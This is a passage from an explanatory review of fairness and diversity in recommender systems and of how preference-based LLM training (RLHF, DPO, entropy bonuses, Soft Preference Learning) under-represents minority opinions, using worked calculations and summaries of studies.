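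Wang and Joachims's own method, TSFD Rank, first calculates how often each film should appear in each position to maximise user fairness without giving films with Black or white lead actors less exposure than they merit. It then searches for the most diverse set of lists that produces those frequencies. User fairness was 1.466, close to the maximum. The search barely raised diversity, from 1.0442 for an arbitrary set of lists to 1.0443, and diversity could not have exceeded 1.0553 at those frequencies.

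### Levelling down

Critics of fairness methods use the term "levelling down" for making groups equal by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that this happens because it is mathematically convenient, and that only levelling up, which makes the disadvantaged group better off, is morally and legally satisfactory.

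In a simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a platform showed fewer high-stakes advertisements when it had to show them equally to men and women. Men's utility fell and women's stayed the same. When the researchers also fixed the total number of these advertisements, women's utility rose, men's fell, and the platform bore more of the loss.

The film experiment is a less clear case. If the rough estimate is right, the minority gained slightly, so the result is not strictly levelling down. Even then, most of the increase in equality would have come from the majority's loss.

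Results from real viewing data are similar. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems*, trained a standard recommender on MovieLens, a collection of users' film ratings, and compared men with women. They tested adjustments for individual diversity (how different the films on one person's list are) and aggregate diversity (how many different films the system recommends to all users combined), as well as a direct penalty for treating the two groups unequally.

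| Method | Utility | User fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recommender | 0.298 | 0.856 |
| More individual diversity | 0.272 | 0.857 |
| More aggregate diversity | 0.296 | 0.832 |
| Penalty for unequal treatment | 0.255 | 0.953 |

More variety within each list left user fairness unchanged and reduced utility by 9%. More variety across the whole system hardly affected utility but slightly reduced fairness. Only the direct penalty made the groups' results much more equal, and it reduced utility by 14%.

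Zhao and colleagues base their fairness score on the ratio between the two groups' results, so it measures equality regardless of how well either group does. If the score is the worse-off group's utility divided by the better-off group's, then the worse-off group must have lost utility under all three adjustments, whatever the groups' sizes. The direct penalty would then have achieved the highest fairness score while making both groups worse off. This can't happen with Wang and Joachims's formula, because lowering every group's utility always lowers the score. The MovieLens test covers only one type of recommender and three runs of each method, so other systems may behave differently.

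### Diversification that follows the majority

The diversity objective in the film experiment strongly rewarded lists that covered every genre. Many established diversification methods reward this much less. *Diversification as Risk Minimization* (Takehi, Diaz and Sakai, 2025) examines a common approach that scores a list separately for each intent, then averages the scores, weighting each intent by how many users have it. If the score for each intent is the average relevance of the results, this gives the same total as ignoring intents, because it adds up the same numbers in a different order.

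Suppose 51% of users want one thing and 49% want another, and each result is relevant to only one of these intents. A list with two results for the larger group scores 0.51. A list with one result for each group scores 0.50. The measure is supposed to reward diversity, but it gives the higher score to the list that offers nothing to almost half the users.

Takehi and colleagues propose measuring how badly a list serves the worst-served fraction of users, which they set at 10% in most tests. For each intent, they calculate how far the list falls short of the best possible list for that intent, then average the shortfall over those users. Their algorithm builds a list one result at a time, always adding the result that most reduces this average.

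The tests used 95 queries from a Japanese search collection, 50 web queries and the ratings of 42,902 MovieLens users. In most settings, the established diversification methods protected the worst-served intents no better than ordinary ranking by relevance. Giving diversity more weight left the results close to ordinary ranking over most of the range, and both average relevance and protection collapsed when diversity was the only goal. In its best result, on a 25-item list, the new algorithm reduced the worst-case shortfall by 33% and average relevance by only 2%. Focusing on the worst-served 5% typically reduced the shortfall by 20–30% and average relevance by 3–5%.

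This suggests that an algorithm can protect neglected intents with little loss when lists are long and its objective explicitly targets those intents. But Takehi and colleagues measured utility by intent, not by user group. In the MovieLens test, the intents were different genres that the same person liked, so a neglected intent was one of that person's lesser interests. The algorithm also cannot help much when only one result is visible. In the 51/49 example, either choice leaves the worst-served 10% with nothing, so the algorithm picks the result with the higher average utility, which is the one that serves the majority.

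### Users with niche tastes

Recommenders tend to favour items that are already popular, which disadvantages people with unusual tastes. In a simulation with a single recommender, *Decoupled Recommender Systems* (2025) found that users with niche tastes had much lower utility than mainstream users. *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same problem in real data, dividing 6,040 MovieLens users into three equal groups by how much they liked popular films. Two of the four standard algorithms it examined recommended only the most popular films to everyone, including the group that liked them least.

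They then tested several remedies and measured how much the mix of popular and obscure films on each person's list differed from the mix in that person's past ratings, with zero meaning a perfect match.

| Method | Share of all films recommended to someone | Mismatch with users' tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recommender | 19.4% | 0.368 |
| Evening out exposure across films | 51.9% | 0.302 |
| Matching each user's past mix | 28.1% | 0.152 |

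Evening out exposure brought far more of the catalogue into recommendations, but many of the added films appeared on only a few lists, and the match with users' tastes improved only modestly. Matching each user's past mix recommended fewer films but halved the remaining mismatch, and it worked about equally well for all three groups. It was slightly less accurate, with a precision of 0.289 compared with 0.300. On data from the music service Last.fm, the same method also recommended the largest share of the catalogue, so variety and a good match do not always conflict.

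These results are broken down by user group, but they measure popularity, not utility. As Abdollahpouri and colleagues acknowledge, a documentary and a film noir may be equally obscure without appealing to the same person. A list can therefore match someone's taste for obscure films and still contain films they won't like.

### More varied images without lower engagement

The experiments so far used existing datasets or simulations. *Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja and colleagues, 2023) reports what happened when the image-sharing platform Pinterest diversified the skin tones in its fashion and beauty results. The diversity measure was the share of queries whose top results included every range of skin tones. The simplest method took images from each range in turn. A later method weighed each image's predicted usefulness against its similarity to the images already selected.

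In a five-week test on search results, taking turns raised the diversity measure by 250% and increased engagement. In a ten-week test on recommendations for related products, it raised diversity by 270% with no significant change in engagement. When Pinterest switched the product recommendations to the later method, diversity fell slightly, but the proportion of users who bought something rose by 1.3% and engagement such as clicks and saves rose by more than 5%. The search and product tests each had a few million users per experimental group.

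The researchers suggest that the original system was not making the best possible trade-off, so it could become more diverse without becoming less useful. The type of diversity probably helped too, since someone looking for a particular style of shirt can see it on models with different skin tones and still get the right shirt. Changing an answer's viewpoint is different, because the viewpoint may be what the person cares about.

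Silva and colleagues measured engagement for all users together. Skin tone was a property of the images, and Pinterest did not try to infer users' ethnicity, so the tests cannot show whether people who had rarely seen their own skin tone benefited most. An unchanged average could even hide a loss for some users. Suppose two groups started at the same level of engagement. If one group, with 20% of users, became 8% less engaged and the other became 2% more engaged, the average would not change.

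### When the system can tell users apart

Variety hurts users much less when a recommender can direct each item to the people who want it. Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, studied how much users lose when a system must also treat items fairly. If half the users prefer one item and half prefer another, the system can give everyone their favourite while showing both items equally, but if everyone prefers the same item, any exposure for the other leaves users worse off. For two groups with opposite preferences, they proved that the worst-served user loses least when the groups are equal in size, and loses more as one group becomes dominant. They also built a test recommender for scientific papers, in which groups of users with similar interests lost more for each gain in fairness to items.

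This advantage disappears when the system has little information about a user. According to their theory, fairness to items can at worst lead the system to recommend the least popular items overall to such users, even if it is trying to protect the worst-off user. In the test with scientific papers, users with little data got poor recommendations, but the fairness requirement did not make those recommendations worse on average.

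*Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) tested a different remedy, a separate recommender for niche tastes. It did measure utility by user group. Niche users' average utility rose in 35 of 36 simulated scenarios, with changes ranging from a 4.2% loss to a 192.2% gain. Mainstream users' utility usually changed little. They lost most with an algorithm that recommends items similar to those a person already likes, possibly because its training data became less varied after the niche users left.

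## What entropy bonuses do to majority and minority opinions

The grief prompt doesn't reveal who is asking, so how often each opinion appears depends on the probabilities the model gives them after training. In simple cases, a short calculation gives these probabilities. It shows how ordinary training can almost erase a response that a fifth of users prefer, and how large an entropy bonus it would take to bring that response back.

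### From a fifth of users to one reply in a million

Suppose many people compare the secular reply A with the religious reply B, and 80% prefer A. A Bradley-Terry reward model fits this result when

$$r(A) - r(B) = \log\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \log 4 \approx 1.39$$

The policy then maximises average reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one reply to the other cannot improve the objective. This holds only when r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) has the same value for both replies. Setting the two values equal, and writing p(y) for the share of people who prefer y, gives

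$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{ref}(A)}{\pi_{ref}(B)} \left(\frac{p(A)}{p(B)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The trained policy is proportional to π_ref(y) p(y)^(1/β). Slocum and colleagues, who prove this result, report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the ratio of preferences to a power between 10 and 100. If β is 0.1 and both replies are equally likely under the reference model, the ratio of 4 to 1 becomes 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576 to 1, and the reply that 20% of people prefer appears about once in a million samples.

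A closer split leaves the minority reply with more probability, but often still very little. At β = 0.1, a 60/40 split leaves it with 1.7%. A 51/49 split leaves it with 40% at the same β, but only 1.8% at β = 0.01. The formula also covers more than two responses, under an assumption about how preferences fit together. In the survey on income inequality, where 55% chose a higher minimum wage, a policy trained at β = 0.1 would give that answer 99.996% of the time. The other three answers, which 45% of people chose, would share the remaining 0.004%.

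The divergence penalty, which Slocum and colleagues blame for this, is only partly responsible. Without the penalty the result is worse, because the policy always gives the highest-scoring response, even if only 51% of people prefer it. The penalty resists this collapse, but at the usual settings it is far too weak to preserve the original proportions. A developer could strengthen it by raising β, but this would also tie the policy more closely to the reference model, whose outputs already favor some opinions over others.

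### What the reference model adds

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the term preference collapse in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* and placed more emphasis on the reference model. When β is 1, the exponent in the formula disappears but the reference model's probabilities remain. If the reference model's odds of producing A rather than B are 99 to 1, the trained policy's odds are 396 to 1, and B gets 0.25% instead of 20%. If the reference model never produces B, neither will the trained policy, however many people like it. The researchers also show that the family of alternative penalties known as f-divergences leaves this bias in place.

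To find out how lopsided reference models are in practice, the researchers generated two responses to each prompt and compared their probabilities, using two small open models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model usually favoured one response almost completely, while the reward model's preferences were much more moderate. The researchers suspect that length explains part of the difference. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a longer response usually has a far lower probability than a shorter one. The reference model can therefore put a viewpoint at a disadvantage simply because the people who hold it prefer longer answers.

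### A penalty that reproduces the shares

Xiao and colleagues then worked backwards from the policy they wanted. Their target gives each response a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}}$$

With two replies and an 80/20 split, e^{r(A)} is four times e^{r(B)}, so the target is exactly 80/20, which is proportional sampling. The problem is to find a term R that depends on the reply's probability and makes this target the best policy when training maximises the average of r(y) + R(π(y)).

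At the best policy, a small shift of probability between responses must again make no difference, so r + R(π) + πR′(π) must be the same for every response. At the target, r equals log π plus a constant. Substituting this gives

$$R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi) = -\log \pi + \text{constant}$$

The left-hand side is the derivative of πR(π). Integrating both sides and dividing by π gives

$$R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

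The two constants don't affect which policy is best, so only −log π matters. Its average over the policy's responses is the entropy, so the preference-matching regularizer is an entropy bonus whose weight has to be exactly 1. With a smaller weight, the policy overrepresents the majority opinion, and with a larger one it overrepresents the minority opinion. The proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution and that training finds the best one.

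In the first attempt to use this regularizer on real models, OPT-1.3B's sentences no longer read naturally. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, was about 7 after standard training and 2,344 with the regularizer. Fluent writing normally has low perplexity. Llama-2-7B's perplexity rose much less, from 5.5 to 7.2. OPT has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens (words and word fragments), so it can form about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token strings. Spreading probability evenly over all of them gives an entropy bonus of about 108, compared with the reward difference of 1.39 between A and B. Training with the regularizer therefore favors gibberish unless the reward model scores it extremely low.

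The researchers therefore restricted the entropy bonus to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model, and kept the ordinary penalty for the rest. They measured the divergence between the trained model's preference between two responses and the preference implied by the reward model, where zero is a perfect match. In the best results they highlight, the divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT. Perplexity stayed in the normal range.

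These results show a closer match to the reward model, which is a single score fitted to everyone's choices, but not necessarily to the preferences of any group of people. The responses also became much longer. In the Llama comparison, average length rose from 108 to 254 while reported entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79. The entropy figures appear to be averages per token, so total entropy per response may still have risen. A policy can get a larger total bonus by writing longer answers, which leave more room for small variations, without giving minority viewpoints any more exposure.

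### Separating variety from the pull of the reference model

The method of Slocum and colleagues, Soft Preference Learning, gives the two parts of the standard penalty separate weights, α for entropy and β for the pull towards the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{ref})$$

H(π) is the policy's entropy. H(π, π_ref) is its cross-entropy with the reference model, which is large when the policy gives responses that the reference model finds unlikely. When α equals β, this is the standard objective. The same argument as before gives the best policy for two responses:

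$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{ref}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, p(y)^{1/\alpha}$$

At α = 1 the preference shares keep their original proportions, but the reference model still has some influence, weakened by the exponent β/α. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, a reference model that favours A by a million to one multiplies A's odds by only about 4, but this still gives B 5.9% instead of 20%. If the reference model favours B to the same extent, the two replies come out almost level. Reference models often favour one response almost completely, so the output shares can differ considerably from the preference shares.

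The researchers also give a version for direct preference optimization (DPO). The table below applies the formula to the 80/20 split, with β = 0.1 and a reference model that assigns both replies equal probability.

| Entropy weight α | Ratio α/β | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard training) | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 3.0% |
| 1.0 | 10 | 20.0% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 22.1% |
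| Very large | Very large | Approaches 50% |

Doubling the entropy weight makes B about a thousand times more likely, but B still appears only once in a thousand samples. Beyond α = 1, the bonus gives B more exposure than its support among users justifies. When the reference model is neutral, A remains more likely than B at every setting.

### Counting strings instead of viewpoints

The proportional guarantee applies to individual responses, and two responses count as different even if they differ by one word. Suppose the model can produce ten phrasings of A and only one of B. Each phrasing of A beats B by 4 to 1, and nobody cares which phrasing of A they get. The reward model gives each of the ten phrasings four times the weight of B. With α = 1 and no pull towards the reference model, the probability of B is

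$$\frac{1}{10 \times 4 + 1} = \frac{1}{41} \approx 2.4\%$$

A fifth of people still prefer the religious reply, but the model now gives it to only one person in 41. The model can also overrepresent the minority. If B had forty phrasings and A had one, the model would give B 91% of the time.

A strong pull towards the reference model would prevent this. The ten phrasings share the reference model's probability for A, so when α and β are both 1, adding phrasings leaves A's total unchanged. But the reference model's leaning then carries over in full, so a developer can reduce one distortion only by accepting more of the other. With β at 0.1, the leaning has less effect, but the counting problem returns. If the reference model gives each viewpoint half of its probability and splits A's half evenly between ten phrasings, B gets about 3%.

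*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to an assumption called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that adding an option never changes the ratio between the probabilities of two existing options. Suppose half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, and a model guesses someone's favourite pet. With the options "dog" and "cat", each gets a probability of one half. If "feline" is added, the assumption leads the model to give each option one third, so the probability of "dog" falls just because "cat" has a synonym. A model that treated people who prefer dogs and people who prefer cats as two separate types would keep "dog" at one half and give "cat" and "feline" a quarter each.

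Xu and colleagues acknowledge that standard training mostly avoids this problem, because it only has to find the highest-scoring response, and synonyms of that response don't change which viewpoint wins. Proportional sampling depends on the exact ratios between scores, so the same assumption causes larger errors there.

The form of the feedback matters too. If people chose from all eleven replies at once, each phrasing of A would get about 8% of the choices and B would get 20%. Sampling replies in those proportions would correctly produce A 80% of the time and B 20%. Standard training on the same data would pick B, because it is the most popular single reply. Xu and colleagues produced a similar reversal with real text. Each set of four responses contained one from the older GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The reward model scored GPT-3.5's responses higher, even when a large majority of the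 simulated choices favoured GPT-4.

Duplicates can also alter the scores themselves. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) defines a test in which adding a near-copy of an existing response should barely change the reward function, and proves that the standard way of fitting a reward model fails it. Near-copies are common in this setting because a language model tends to produce many versions of a few answers, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out. Passing the test would make the rewards more reliable but would not solve the grief example, where each phrasing already has the right score relative to B and the error comes from adding up ten of them.

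### A compromise that nobody ranks first

Adding a third viewpoint causes a separate problem. Suppose the secular 80% rank A first, the compromise C second and B last, while the religious 20% rank them in the reverse order. If people compare every pair equally often, A beats B and C by 80 to 20, and C beats B by the same margin. No set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces all three results. The best-fitting scores, with α = 1 and no reference model, give A 66%, C 25% and B 9%.

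B therefore gets less than half of its proportional share, and a response that is nobody's first choice makes up a quarter of the replies. This doesn't contradict the proof by Slocum and colleagues, because the proof assumes for three or more responses that preferences fit the Plackett-Luce model, and those in the grief example don't. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains why compromises do well. A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting method that scores an option by how often it beats a randomly chosen alternative. This ranking favours broadly acceptable responses over ones that some people love and others reject.

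In a related experiment, *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) trained policies on artificial preferences between two options, and standard training gave the less popular one almost no probability. Adding a third option reversed this, so that the same method gave the less popular of the original two nearly all the probability and the more popular one almost none. The paper's proposed alternative looks for a random mixture of options that no other choice would beat in a majority vote. It gave stable results and avoided the distortion from the extra option, but it also put nearly all the probability on the majority's choice.

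### What a preference share leaves out

Even an exact 80/20 policy would not reflect how strongly people feel, because comparisons record only which reply someone prefers. The split is 80/20 whether religious mourners find A hurtful and secular mourners only slightly prefer it, or the secular mourners are the ones who care. Proportional sampling therefore treats the two cases alike, although they call for different policies if the aim is to help the people who lose most.

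The share also mixes disagreement with error. Two situations produce the same data:

- 80% of people always prefer A, and 20% always prefer B.
- Everyone slightly prefers A, but each person picks B by mistake one time in five.

Giving B a fifth of the time reflects what people want in the first case, but gives a fifth of users a worse answer in the second. The training objective cannot distinguish the two cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reviews a proof that comparisons between two responses cannot reveal hidden types of raters, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses.

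Some developers discard information about how opinions split before training begins. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that many prominent systems replace the judgements on each pair with the majority's verdict. An 80/20 split in favour of A is recorded as a unanimous preference for A. A large entropy bonus would still give B some probability, but the amount would depend on the bonus and the details of training, since the data no longer contain the 20%.

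### Tests of Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues tested their method on versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. For the chat experiment, they trained the model on a public set of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, then generated 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They measured variety by how far apart the responses were in meaning and by GPT-4o mini's ratings of how much they disagreed or differed in content. They measured quality by a chatbot benchmark, a separate reward model and closeness to the reference model.

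The usual way to get more variety from a finished model is to raise its temperature. Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off than this on all nine combinations of a variety measure and a quality measure, and it beat more refined sampling methods on six. In stories about a doctor and a relative, the ordinary model kept naming the doctor Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4, it produced more names but sometimes broke down into fragments of code. Soft Preference Learning with a ratio of 2 produced different names and relatives in readable sentences.

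In mathematics, variety helped most when the model had many attempts. On hard grade-school problems, a model trained with a ratio of 1.1 solved 58% within 128 attempts, compared with 49% for ordinary DPO. On a single attempt, it solved slightly fewer hard problems than DPO (1.2% compared with 1.4%) and fewer medium ones (5.8% compared with 9.0%). The gain is therefore useful to a researcher who can generate many answers and keep the best with an automatic checker, but less useful to someone who asks a chatbot a question and usually gets one answer.

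The experiment that came closest to testing minority opinion used the 60 statements of the Political Compass, an online quiz about economic and social views. Each model wrote 32 responses per statement, and GPT-4o mini rated each response from strong disagreement to strong agreement. With a ratio of 2, the ratings varied more than under ordinary DPO. They varied about as much as under DPO at a temperature of 1.4, but the text was more coherent.

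This shows that an entropy bonus can affect political positions as well as names and wording. But the researchers measured the spread of the ratings and did not compare the ratings with any population's views. A model that strongly agreed half the time and strongly disagreed half the time would get the maximum score, even on a statement that 95% of people reject. None of the experiments measured utility by group or had people with minority preferences judge the responses.

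The researchers found their method worked best with α between the standard setting and 1. Quality declined as α rose, although the text stayed mostly readable even at a ratio of 11, the only chat setting they tested that reaches proportionality. They suggest noise in the data is one reason. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the chat dataset, and much of that disagreement may be random. If so, giving the majority extra weight helps cancel individual raters' mistakes, as a vote would.

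That defence applies only to the part of the disagreement that is error. Where people disagree because of a settled difference in values, the same extra weight removes a minority's preferred answer. This effect can be large even at settings that look moderate. At a ratio of 2, which the researchers used for their main examples, the formula gives a reply preferred by 20% of people a probability of one in a thousand.

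### Moral reasoning with a single rubric

If several answers to a moral dilemma are defensible, one might expect a method that preserves variety to do well on moral questions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* using MoReBench, a set of dilemmas with human-written scoring rubrics. The public part covers everyday conflicts of values, and the theory part tests reasoning within a particular framework, such as utilitarianism or care ethics.

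One study compared four methods that maximise reward (PPO, GRPO, REINFORCE++ and DAPO) with FlowRL, which aims to give each response a probability that rises exponentially with its reward. An entropy bonus produces the same kind of target, but the reward here comes from a rubric, so the probabilities are unrelated to how many people prefer an answer.

A judge model decides which rubric items each response satisfies. The reward is the weighted share of desirable items satisfied minus the weighted share of undesirable ones, and ranges from −1 to 1. GPT-5 would have cost too much to use as the judge throughout training, so the researchers trained a small model to imitate it. The small model agreed with GPT-5 on 87% of decisions for the public part but only 69% for the theory part. The table gives the average score for a single response.

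| Method | Public, Qwen2.5-7B | Public, Llama3.1-8B | Theory, Qwen2.5-7B | Theory, Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

DAPO came first in all four comparisons, so matching a distribution was not necessary for a high score. But FlowRL came second in three of them and beat PPO and GRPO in all four. The ranking may depend as much on the details of each algorithm as on whether it preserves variety, and FlowRL was the only distribution-matching method in the study.

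The researchers also took several questions and mapped 500 high-scoring responses to each by meaning. In the six cases they present, answers to mathematics problems formed several separate clusters, while answers to moral dilemmas gathered around one. In another example, a fashion blogger has to decide whether to praise a poor dress in return for career opportunities. All six responses, two each from DAPO, REINFORCE++ and FlowRL, recommended an honest but constructive review and a private message to the brand, even though FlowRL's target is more varied.

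A single rubric can't show whether this uniformity harms a minority, because it gives a response the same score whoever reads it. Suppose A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.6 on the grief prompt. Always giving A scores 0.7, while giving A 80% of the time and B 20% scores 0.68. The mixed policy scores slightly lower whether religious mourners make up 1% of users or half of them, and whether B helps them a little or a lot. Detecting harm would require separate scores from the groups concerned.

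Zhang, Liu and colleagues define diversity as finding different high-reward solutions, and they list diversity "with respect to minorities" as another meaning of the word. The abstract of a later version, *Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment*, adds that the results do not make diversity unimportant, because the need for it depends on what the evaluator rewards. The experiment is good evidence that reward maximisation can satisfy a shared rubric, but it does not show whether that rubric rewards the answers that people with minority values want.

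### Training on opinion shares directly

A developer who already knows how opinion divides on a question can train a model to match those shares without a reward model or an entropy bonus. Cao and colleagues did this in 2025 with survey answers from different countries, according to *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), which uses their method as a baseline. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) examines how well such training carries over to new questions and what else it changes.

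Jo used Llama-3.2 1B, a very small model, and 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. One question asks what priority the government should give to education spending. Of the people surveyed, 53.8% chose "a top priority", 34.0% "important, but not a top priority", 8.2% "a lower priority" and 3.9% "should not be done". The training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities for the options equal these percentages. Because the survey supplies the options, different wordings of one opinion cannot take probability from another opinion.

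| Method | Average distance from survey answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Direct training, tested on unseen questions | 0.13 |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |

The last method needs the correct answer for every question, so a developer could not use it on new ones. Direct training came close to it without that information. Temperature and a plain entropy bonus both flatten the probabilities without changing their order. If the original model gives a higher probability to an answer that most people reject, more randomness can at best make the options equally likely, while direct training can reverse their order.

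Training on one topic usually improved the match on others. Training on politics or the pandemic, for example, improved it on questions about trust in institutions. Results were weaker when the model had to write its own answers to questions from the game show Family Feud, such as naming something people read besides books. Jo grouped 100 generated answers by meaning and compared the groups with the responses of 100 people, using a distance that runs from 0 to 1. On unseen questions, the distance fell by 0.07, to 0.67. The share of questions for which the model produced none of the people's answers fell from about 30% to 20%.

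The training also had side effects. After learning the survey shares, the model did worse on most topics in a general knowledge test. After learning the game-show answers, it did better on that test, but it broke off about a third of its short stories early and often told jokes without a punchline. Using a larger model or mixing in other training data might reduce these problems, but Jo tested neither.

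Models may already have some of the information they need. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares the probabilities with which a model picks survey answers to the percentages it writes when asked how people would respond. The written percentages are closer in shape to human opinion, while the probabilities concentrate on one or two options. *Sample What You Say* (2026) addresses this gap by training models to sample according to given percentages. When prompts for opinion questions listed the target percentages, the trained models followed them more closely than the best prompting method did. The models only had to follow the percentages, so someone still had to supply accurate ones.

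For a request like the grief prompt, a developer would need a survey of what mourners want and a way to recognise each viewpoint in free text. Jo leaves how to recognise the viewpoints as an open problem.

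## What each group of users receives from a varied model

Suppose the secular 80% of mourners get a utility of 1 from the secular reply A and 0 from the religious reply B, and the religious 20% get the reverse. If the model gives A with probability q and B otherwise, the expected utility is q for a secular mourner and 1 − q for a religious mourner.

| Policy | Secular group | Religious group | Average over all users |
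|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Proportional sampling (80% A, 20% B) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Even split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Each user's preferred reply | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first three policies don't depend on who is asking, and under each of them the two groups' utilities add up to 1. Extra variety therefore raises each religious mourner's utility by as much as it lowers each secular mourner's. There are four secular mourners for every religious one, so average utility falls. With only these two replies, an entropy bonus cannot be a Pareto improvement over always giving A.

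The choice between the three depends on how much weight the worse-off group gets. Average utility favours always giving A. Wang and Joachims's user-fairness function, with the logarithm as its concave function, gives

$$0.8 \log q + 0.2 \log(1-q)$$

The slope of this expression is 0.8/q − 0.2/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.8, so proportional sampling is the best of these policies by that standard. An egalitarian standard, which counts only the worse-off group, favours the even split because it maximises the smaller of q and 1 − q. Under any of these mixtures, a group's utility is an average over people who get the reply they want and people who get nothing of value.

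### A compromise changes the order

Now add the compromise, response C, and suppose it is worth 0.7 to everyone.

| Policy | A | B | C | Secular group | Religious group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional sampling | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Uniform mix | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Always C | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| One third A, two thirds C | 33% | 0% | 67% | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

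Both groups are better off always getting C, which has zero entropy, than getting the uniform mix, which has the highest entropy possible with three replies. The policy in the last row serves the secular group as well as proportional sampling does and more than doubles the religious group's utility. It also maximises the logarithmic function now that C is available. It never gives B, so anyone tracking how often religious replies appear would record a loss for the religious group, even though that group gained.

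These results depend on how much C is worth to each group. If it were worth less than 0.5 to each, an even split between A and B would be better than C, and the logarithmic function would again lead to proportional sampling.

An entropy bonus helps the religious group here, but inefficiently. With a neutral reference model, ordinary training at a weight of 0.1 produces A almost every time, so utility is close to 1 for the secular group and close to 0 for the religious group. An entropy weight of 1 produces the mix of 66% A, 25% C and 9% B calculated earlier, which gives the secular group 0.83 and the religious group 0.27. A weight of 2 gives them 0.72 and 0.41. Mixtures of only A and C that kept the secular group at 0.83 and 0.72 would give the religious group about 0.39 and 0.66. The bonus does less well because it puts some of the probability on B, which has no value to secular mourners,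 when C would serve religious mourners with a much smaller loss to everyone else.

### When users can choose from several replies

Variety is worth much more if each user sees several replies and picks one. Under proportional sampling, the chance that four independent samples include B at least once is

$$1 - 0.8^4 \approx 0.59$$

The religious group's utility rises from 0.2 to 0.59, and the secular group's rises from 0.8 to almost 1. The uniform mix also now beats C for both groups. Someone in either group who picks the best of four samples from the mix can expect a utility of 0.93, while four copies of C are still worth 0.7. Even the best of two samples has an expected utility of 0.79.

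Sampling several replies helps the minority only if the model already gives its preferred reply a substantial probability. At the setting where Soft Preference Learning gives B one time in a thousand, four samples include it only 0.4% of the time. Random sampling is also an inefficient way to fill a small menu, since a developer with room for two replies could show A and B side by side and give both groups a utility of 1. All these figures assume that users read every option, recognise the one they want and don't mind the effort, which may not be true of someone in mourning.

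### Ways to combine the groups' utilities

A welfare function turns the utilities of many people into one score that a developer can maximise. The utilitarian function takes their average and the egalitarian function takes the lowest. Nash welfare multiplies them. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) writes it for N users as

$$W_{\text{Nash}} = \left(\prod_{u=1}^{N} G_u\right)^{1/N}$$

where G_u is user u's satisfaction. One user with almost nothing pulls the whole score towards zero. In that paper's tests with 12 and 100 users, most of the existing training methods left at least one user in that position.

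*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* compares a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but Nash welfare is higher for the first, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Maximising a product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms, so the logarithmic function used above is Nash welfare with each user counted once. Nash welfare is useful when nobody knows how strongly each group feels, because doubling all of one group's utilities adds a constant to the logarithmic score and leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas the egalitarian policy could change completely.

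A system also loses utility while it learns such a policy from comparisons. Ahmed and Ghasemi (2026), in *Multi-User Dueling Bandits*, study this loss for a system that must find the option with the highest Nash welfare by asking D users, whose favourites may differ, to compare K options over T rounds. They prove that in the hardest cases the loss grows at least in proportion to T^(2/3) times the cube root of K or D, whichever is smaller. Going from one user to eight therefore doubles this lower bound if there are at least eight options.

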